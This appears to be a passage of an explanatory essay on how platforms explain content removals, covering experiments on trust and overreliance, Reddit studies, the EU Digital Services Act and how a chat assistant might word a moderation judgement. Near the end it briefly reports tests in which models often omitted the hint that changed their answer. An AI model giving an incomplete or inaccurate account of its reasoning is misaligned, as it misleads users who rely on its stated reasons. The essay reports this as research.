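People whose posts are removed still complain about a lack of information. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) says that TikTok may restore a post after reviewing its removal, but "you still don't know what they think you did wrong". An author who gets the roller-coaster joke back this way can't tell whether the platform would hide the same joke next week.

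### Experiments on fairness and trust

Most of the experiments on this question date from before 2025. In the largest, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 internet users in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal an offensive post, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The post contained either profanity or hate speech, for example against Mexicans in the American version. The moderator was either an employee with an ordinary first name or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice took one of three forms:

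- It said only that the post broke the platform's rules.
- It sent readers to the community guidelines, with a working link.
- It gave the specific reason, either profanity or hate speech.

Participants then rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales. The table shows how the second and third notices changed ratings of the algorithm, compared with the first notice, when it removed profanity:

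| | Link to guidelines | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Trust in the moderator | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Transparency | +0.04 | +0.41 |

Only the two decreases with the link and the increase in transparency with the specific reason were statistically significant. The effects were similar for hate speech. When the moderator was human, the link's effect on fairness nearly disappeared.

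The link may have irritated people because it left them to work out which rule the post had broken. A specific reason made the process seem more open, but it didn't make the result seem fairer or the moderator more trustworthy. People rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points fairer than the removal of profanity, a difference over three times the effect of the link.

When given no explanation, people rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human (4.90 against 4.66), the opposite of what Gonçalves and colleagues had expected. When given a specific reason, people rated the two as about equally transparent.

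The participants were bystanders, and the moderator had correctly identified the profanity or hate speech every time. Most people already thought the outcome was fair, with an average rating of 5.45 out of 7, so explanations had little room to raise the rating. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to a specific reason after a mistaken removal. A good explanation might then make people rate the decision as less fair, because they could see what had gone wrong.

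*Effect of Transparency and Trust on Acceptance of Automatic Online Comment Moderation* (Brunk, Mattern and Riehle, 2019) reports an online experiment in which transparency was a precondition for trusting an automatic moderation system but had no effect on whether people accepted the system.

The effect of an explanation may depend on who moderates a post and whom the post targets. Wang and Kim told 478 people that an AI, a human or both together had removed hate speech, with or without an explanation. Overall, people trusted and accepted the decision about equally whoever had made it. When there was an explanation, they trusted joint decisions more than human-only ones, which made them more willing to accept the removal. But this happened only when the hate speech targeted Muslims, not gay people. On that evidence, a platform couldn't rely on this effect for the roller-coaster post.

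*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) tested how the chance to give feedback affects trust in content moderation. Its 676 participants considered how an AI, a human or both had classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Some got no information about how the system worked, some got information, and some could also give the algorithm feedback. Being able to give feedback raised trust because it increased people's sense of agency. This is encouraging if the platform uses the feedback, but people might feel the same agency even if nobody reads it.

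### Agreeing with the outcome

Few of these studies vary whether the AI's decision was right. Molina and Sundar varied whether the post was flagged, but their main results concern trust, which is desirable only if the AI is trustworthy.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) randomly varied the outcome of moderation decisions about nine real Facebook posts that divided opinion. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four decisions, in which the post had either been left up or taken down with a brief note of the type of violation. The supposed decision maker was a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

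Participants answered five questions about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the decision maker, for a total score between 5 and 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms, the largest gap between any two decision makers. Each step closer to the outcome a participant wanted made about as much difference, adding about 1.9 points. No decision maker clearly made people more tolerant of outcomes they disliked.

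These posts had no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows how people react to decisions they disagree with, but not whether they can recognise mistakes. Still, like Kizilcec's grading experiment, it suggests that an author's low opinion of a decision is weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

The penalty also affects how fair a decision seems. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) had 200 Americans read about moderators who removed a post and either warned its author or banned them permanently. When the post was racist or sexist but legal, participants rated the fairness of warnings at about 4.2 out of 5 on average, and bans at about 3.7. The study didn't vary the explanation, but if a platform bans someone over the roller-coaster joke, a lighter penalty may do more than a better-worded explanation to make the decision seem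 fair to the joke's author.

### What authors post afterwards

Reddit's moderators often explain a removal in a public comment under the post, so researchers can see what the post's author does next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that offering an explanation reduced the odds that moderators would remove that person's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

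The study's abstract prompted a discussion titled *Transparency in moderation really matters* among people who run online forums. One commenter argued that a notice should give a reason the post's author can act on, and that calling a post "inappropriate" was too vague.

Newer research supports this. For *Balancing Acts*, Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu studied about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that users broke fewer rules after a removal and their later posts received more upvotes. Both changes were larger when moderators gave an explanation or guidelines.

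Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. Since everyone in the data had received a message, the study can't show whether explaining is better than staying silent. It compares different senders and styles of message, using three measures of what authors did next:

- self-censorship, an unusually steep fall in how often they posted
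- resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals
- compliance, the absence of both

The first two are probabilities between 0 and 1, and the third follows from them:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

Compliance was about 8 percentage points higher after messages from bots than after messages from shared moderator-team accounts, and about 5 points higher than after messages from individual moderators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take automated messages less personally. But bots also handle different cases. More than half of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new to post, and only about 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% for team accounts. Within each type of violation, compliance was still higher after bot messages, and the gap was larger for serious violations, but bots may also get the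 clearer cases within each type.

Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, particularly after harmful or illegal posts, while messages that gave causes and reasons were associated with less. A platform that wants to explain itself better might therefore do well to add a reason without adding much text. This is uncertain, though, because moderators may write at greater length to people who already seem likely to break the rules again.

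All these measures are unreliable when a removal is wrong. Suppose the rule allows the roller-coaster joke, but the platform hides it anyway. If the author then stops joking with friends in this way, the author would count as compliant. If the author carries on and the platform keeps hiding harmless jokes, the author would count as resistant. A fall in later removals can therefore mean that people have learned the rules or that they have given up something the rules allow.

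Public explanations also reach other readers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) examined two large Reddit communities, r/AskReddit and r/science, and compared users who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation with similar users who hadn't. The study assumed that those who commented had seen the explanation. These bystanders later posted more and interacted more with others, but the quality of their posts didn't improve significantly. Seeing moderators explain themselves may make people more comfortable taking part without teaching them much about the rules.

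### Removals that may have been mistakes

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, looked at whether removed posts had broken the rules. They asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448, mostly about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten other Arab users judged each post. About 60% of these users thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% would have left them up.

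Facebook's actual error rate may be lower than 60%, because people who supply posts for a study like this probably choose removals they resent, and the annotators' reading of the rules may be wrong. But the finding still shows why acceptance is a poor goal in itself. If even some of these removals were mistakes, a more soothing notice would have made them harder to discover.

Magdy and colleagues also describe a blunt rule, similar to an automatic flag for "sissy". In 2024, Facebook said it had been banning posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and would now remove them only if they broke its rules in some other way. If a notice had named the word, people whose posts were removed would have learned that Facebook had ignored the context. A more plausible reason might have hidden this.

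During the conflict in 2021, some users evaded Facebook's detection by writing Arabic in an old style without dots, which people could read but the software couldn't. Facebook would then have removed fewer of their posts, and a study that counted only removals would have recorded an improvement.

### Complaining under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, an author who thinks a removal was wrong can follow a route set out in the Digital Services Act.

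Article 17 requires the platform to give the author of a restricted post a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must describe the restriction, including how long it lasts and where it applies, and the facts behind the decision. It must say whether it acted on someone's report or on its own initiative, and give information about any use of automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. It must also identify the law or platform rule, explain why the post breaks it, and tell the author how to challenge the decision. A bare link to the community guidelines, like the one in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, would not be enough.

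The law requires reasons as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow, but not a full account of how the model reached its output. For the roller-coaster post, a platform could write that it used AI to find the post and that the post demeans gay men, in breach of its rule on slurs. That might satisfy much of Article 17, but adding "We did not look at earlier messages between you and your friend" would help the author know which evidence to send.

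The author can next file an internal complaint under Article 20. Platforms must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after telling the author about the decision. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. Someone who reported a post, such as a person hurt by the joke, can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up.

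Under Article 20, a platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This doesn't guarantee that the staff will judge each complaint independently. If an AI drafts a rationale for rejecting a complaint and a staff member approves it after a quick read, the decision may reflect the same overreliance on AI that led to the removal. The platform must give reasons for its answer, so the post's author at least gets another chance to find the mistake.

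Under Article 21, the author can choose an out-of-court settlement body, certified by a national regulator, to hear the dispute. They can do this whether or not the platform has already rejected a complaint. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can charge users no more than a nominal fee, and if it sides with the author, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the author's reasonable expenses.

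The platform has to engage in good faith, but the dispute settlement body can't impose a binding settlement, so an author may win and still not get the post back. The author can also go to court at any stage, though few people would do so over a joke. Article 17 applies to hosting services of every size, while Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt small and micro enterprises.

### Fewer appeals, more mistakes

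For authors, appealing a decision is the equivalent of overriding it, so a notice can reduce appeals without making authors better at spotting mistakes.

In this invented example, a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Its appeal reviewers restore 90% of the wrongly removed posts that reach them and none of the correctly removed ones. The platform could send a bare notice, a persuasive one that makes every author half as likely to appeal, or an informative one that helps authors judge whether their posts were wrongly removed.

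| | Bare | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right removals | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Posts restored | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 28% | 28% | 51% |
| Wrong removals left uncorrected | 64 | 82 | 46 |

The persuasive notice leads to the fewest appeals, half as many as the bare notice, but leaves 18 more mistakes uncorrected. The informative notice reduces appeals from 130 to 105 but still results in 18 more mistakes being corrected than with the bare notice. If we treat appeals as overrides, posters' ability to distinguish mistaken decisions from correct ones (d′) is 1.03 with the bare notice, 0.80 with the persuasive one and 1.90 with the informative one.

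Acceptance is therefore a good result when the author's post broke the rules. A platform that counts only complaints would choose the persuasive notice, and a platform that judges itself by its reversal rate would be wary of the informative notice, because half of the appeals succeed.

The platform makes the same 100 mistakes in all three cases, an error rate of 10%. The reversal rate differs because authors with a good case are more likely to appeal. Someone who read "28% of appeals succeed" as "28% of removals are wrong" would overestimate the error rate nearly threefold.

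The number of reversals can also understate the error rate. With the bare notice, the platform restores 36 of the 1,000 posts, but most of the wrongly removed posts are never appealed, so 3.6% is only a minimum. Even that assumes the appeal reviewers were right to restore all 36. In real cases, they can also make mistakes, or restore a post because its author has supplied facts that the first reviewer didn't have.

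According to Alsup, Reddit's moderators removed over 204 million posts in the first half of 2025. If 1% of those removals were wrong, about two million people would have had grounds for complaint. A count of successful appeals would include only those who noticed the removal, thought it worth contesting and persuaded someone. Settlement bodies see even fewer of these cases, because many people will have given up before reaching them. A random sample of removals, including uncontested ones, would give a better estimate of the error rate, but hateful posts that the platform wrongly left up would need a separate sample.

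## Ways to prompt scrutiny where it is needed

A platform can change the review procedure without changing the explanation. For example, it could hide the AI's flag until the reviewer has judged the post, or have the AI argue against the reviewer's decision. Such procedures are meant to make people think before they agree with the AI. Most take extra time, and some make people reject good advice along with bad.

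### Judging first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps, such as checklists, that interrupt a snap judgement. The 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photos of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. In one version, participants answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

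When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants picked the same one 48% of the time under these procedures, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases instead of 8%, though people with no AI found it in 49%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with the procedures and 56% with immediate suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

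The three procedures didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first caused the improvement. Participants also rated the system about 0.3 points more complex on a five-point scale.

A newer paper, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found that judging first made overreliance worse. In its experiment, 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. The odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's as for those who saw the AI's straight away. People who predicted first also agreed with the AI slightly more overall, though that difference could be due to chance. Judging first took about ten extra seconds per student.

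The two experiments may disagree because the AI made different kinds of mistakes. In the meal task, the AI overlooked an ingredient, and someone who had already noticed, say, a bowl of rice could see the mistake. A wrong prediction is much harder to spot from a student's grades. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view of it.

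Judging first also changed how explanations affected trust. People who made their own prediction first reported more trust in the AI when it gave explanations (3.34 out of 5, against 3.20 without them), while those who saw the AI's prediction immediately reported less (3.09 against 3.25). An explanation tested in one workflow may therefore have a different effect in another.

This procedure would take up a lot of moderators' time. Ten seconds is more than half of the 18 seconds that the moderators Calabrese and colleagues studied spent on a post. Moderators could also guess the AI's verdict, because many posts reach them only after the AI has flagged them. A platform could mix in unflagged posts, but reviewing those would take even more time.

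### Detail on request

Letting people open an explanation only when they want it should save time. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate how likely each of four Germans was to earn more than the median income. One group could click to see a simple statistical model's evidence for and against an above-median income.

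Only 63% of this group opened both sides for all four cases. They took 52 seconds per estimate, slightly less than the 56 seconds taken by people who saw the same evidence from the start. This group's estimates were the least accurate, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

Providing detail on request also depends on people knowing when they need it, and a reviewer who has mistaken the roller-coaster joke for an attack does not know to ask.

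### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller wants decision aids to work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

The person first narrows the choice to a few plausible options, sometimes with the system's help. They then choose one to examine, see the evidence for and against it, and repeat this with other options until they are ready to decide. Miller draws on research showing that experts think of likely options by intuition and then test them one by one. A recommendation can fix their attention on one option too soon.

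*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a test in which 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| Explanation with the AI's answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
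| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

These rates give a d′ of about 0.28 for the recommendation, 0.12 for the explanation with the answer hidden, and 0.61 for the evidence on all three prices. Evaluative AI therefore seems to have both improved people's judgement and made them more doubtful, and it took no extra time. But the AI was unusually bad. If the rates stayed the same and both kinds of error mattered equally, the recommendation would lead to fewer errors once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

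Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a verdict. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone chose medium.

In Kornowicz's experiment, however, evidence without a recommendation didn't make estimates significantly better than no AI help, and it added 10 to 15 seconds to each. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the 20 facts on average, while the groups with AI mentioned between 1.6 and 2.0. People seem to have left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave no recommendation. But each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

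Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed. Another group explored evidence without a recommendation, and the amount they needed didn't differ significantly from that of people without AI. But this group was no better at the task, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task did better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

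Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. That rules out most of a moderation queue, but evaluative AI may suit difficult appeals, where a platform has more reason to spend a few minutes on one post.

### An AI that argues back

An AI can also argue for the side the person hasn't taken. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended answers with one that only analysed the case and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether or not the AI was accurate.

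Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tried something similar on a task closer to moderation, in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. Users of X can write community notes that add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In the experiment, 893 people in the United States each wrote a note about a political post, received feedback from GPT-4 and revised the note. The feedback argued against the note, supported it or restated it. Another 1,354 people, both Democrats and Republicans, rated the notes before and after revision.

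Writers used less of the feedback when it argued against them, as measured by how closely their revised notes resembled it. But the more feedback writers used, the more likely their notes were to improve. Among Republican raters, this link was stronger for opposing feedback than for supportive feedback, while among Democratic raters it was almost equally strong for both. Telling writers that a human expert had written the feedback made no significant difference.

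These results don't prove that opposing feedback improves notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri assigned the feedback at random, but the writers chose how much of it to use, and those who used more may have been more careful anyway. And the raters judged how helpful the notes were, which isn't the same as how accurate they were.

If a reviewer confirmed the roller-coaster flag, the AI could point out that the writer is inviting a friend onto a ride and that "sissy" may just mean "coward". If the reviewer cleared the flag, the AI could argue for restoring it. But an AI that always objects will also object to correct decisions. The better the reviewers are, the more often its objections will waste their time or lead them to abandon a correct answer.

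### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing a chatbot's advice. They had 400 people answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation, while the others saw one of these:

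- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with highlights on words that the model was unsure of
- an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it

The table shows what people did on the law school questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.70 |
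| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | 0.53 |

Each change reduced overreliance on at least one measure, but the changes generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice taken, and only on the law school questions. On the jar task, people who had to work out the unstated number adjusted their estimates towards bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but towards good advice only 67% of the time instead of 91%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first estimate. All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful.

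The reminder's success may not last. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. The result was also the best of several comparisons (p = 0.04), so it may be partly due to chance.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Reviewers who read "This system often misreads jokes between friends" know which flags to check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every flag in the queue.

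A confidence level can also direct people's scrutiny to particular cases, because it varies from one decision to the next. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI that gave a recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. When the AI was right and explained its general rules, people decided correctly about 73% of the time if it reported high confidence, but only about half the time if it reported low confidence, by the fitted model's estimates. The low-confidence cases may have been harder, but people probably also rejected good advice because the reported confidence was low. Showing uncertainty is worth that drawback only when low confidence signals a higher risk of error.

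### Who responds

Procedures that demand more thought might mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition." Buçinca and colleagues checked for this by splitting their participants into halves with higher and lower need for cognition.

When the AI was wrong, the procedures raised the share of people who got the whole meal task right from 2% to 11% in the half with the higher need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% in the other half. The second increase could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both halves improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such procedures widen the gap between people with higher and lower need for cognition, but their results support this only for the harder task.

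Cau and Spano found a different pattern when the AI was both wrong and unsure. People with a low need for cognition followed it about 28% of the time when it explained its general rules, but only 11% when it explained the particular case. People with a high need for cognition followed it more often when it explained the case (about 24%) than when it explained its rules (17%). One possible reason is that people who read explanations closely are more likely to be persuaded by a bad argument. But this comparison is based on 133 decisions across four groups, so a few different choices could have changed it.

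Platforms therefore have little basis for assigning explanations by personality, and adapting them to the case looks more promising. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports that displays based on whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right reduced overtrust without causing undertrust. Buçinca et al. and Spillner et al. both suggest using demanding procedures only in selected cases. For instance, a moderation platform could require a first judgement only when a flag depends on a word that people often reclaim.

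### How a chat assistant should explain itself

Someone who asks a chat assistant for advice usually goes through no special procedure to prompt scrutiny, so much depends on how the assistant words its answer. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to express exactly as much confidence as they have. It also tells them not to lie about their reasoning and to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it.

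OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. It ranks hedging above confidence when an answer is wrong, but below it when the answer is right. OpenAI also tells models not to mislead users by withholding important information, and to describe significant views fairly when a question has several reasonable answers.

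Experiments partly support the advice on confidence. People seem to act on stated confidence, so an assistant that sounds too sure can do harm. But people may also reject correct answers that sound unsure, and hedging every answer would in effect be a general warning.

It is harder to make a model honest about its reasons. In Anthropic's tests, models often didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer, so a model's account of its reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. It is safer for an assistant to give reasons the user can check against the facts than to describe how it reached its answer.

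No method of encouraging independent judgement has worked reliably either. Asking for the user's view first increased overreliance in the student drop-out experiment, and giving evidence for every option improved people's judgement in only one of the three experiments described above. Users may also dislike the effort. Although only three of the more than 100 people Miller asked at a talk said they would prefer Bluster as a friend, people in the meal experiment performed best when the AI was wrong if they used the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings might therefore remove the features that help people catch its mistakes.

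How much an assistant should explain depends on what a mistake would cost and whether the user would notice it. Suppose someone asks for a tidier version of the opening hours of six shops, and the assistant puts them in a table. It could add:

> I used a table so you can compare the days. I can change it to a list if you prefer.

A longer explanation would add little, because the user can see the whole result, knows what it is for, and can have it changed in seconds. Reading a paragraph on the merits of tables would take longer than replacing a table that was the wrong choice.

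A volunteer who moderates a forum might instead paste in the roller-coaster post and the forum's rules, and ask whether the post breaks them. The assistant could reply, "Yes, it demeans gay men by equating them with weakness." That is short and persuasive, but it gives the moderator almost nothing to check. A better reply would be:

> I think it may break rule 4, but it's a close call. Rule 4 bans slurs against gay people, except when gay people use them among themselves. My decision depends on "sissy", which people often use to demean gay men. The best case for leaving the post up is that the writer is urging a friend onto a ride, so "sissy" may just mean "coward". It may also be a joke between two gay friends, which the rule allows. I can't see who they are or how they usually talk. If earlier messages show that they joke like this, I'd leave it up.

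Stating the rule reveals the exception that the short reply left out. Naming the deciding word lets the moderator see at once whether the assistant has reacted to the wrong thing. The contrary reading gives the moderator an alternative to test. Having an alternative helped the German users in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues when the AI was wrong. The missing context matters most here, because the earlier messages could show what the writer meant.

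The opening verdict is harder to justify. Fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw quotations without its verdict and reasoning. The assistant could leave out its first sentence and suggest reading the earlier messages before deciding. But the moderator asked for its opinion, and withholding it would be less open than the developers' guidance suggests. Putting the verdict at the end might be a reasonable compromise.

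The reply is 100 words long, so a professional moderator would probably need more than 18 seconds just to read it. For a busy queue, the assistant could shorten it to "Rule 4: 'sissy'. Possibly a joke between friends. Earlier messages not checked."
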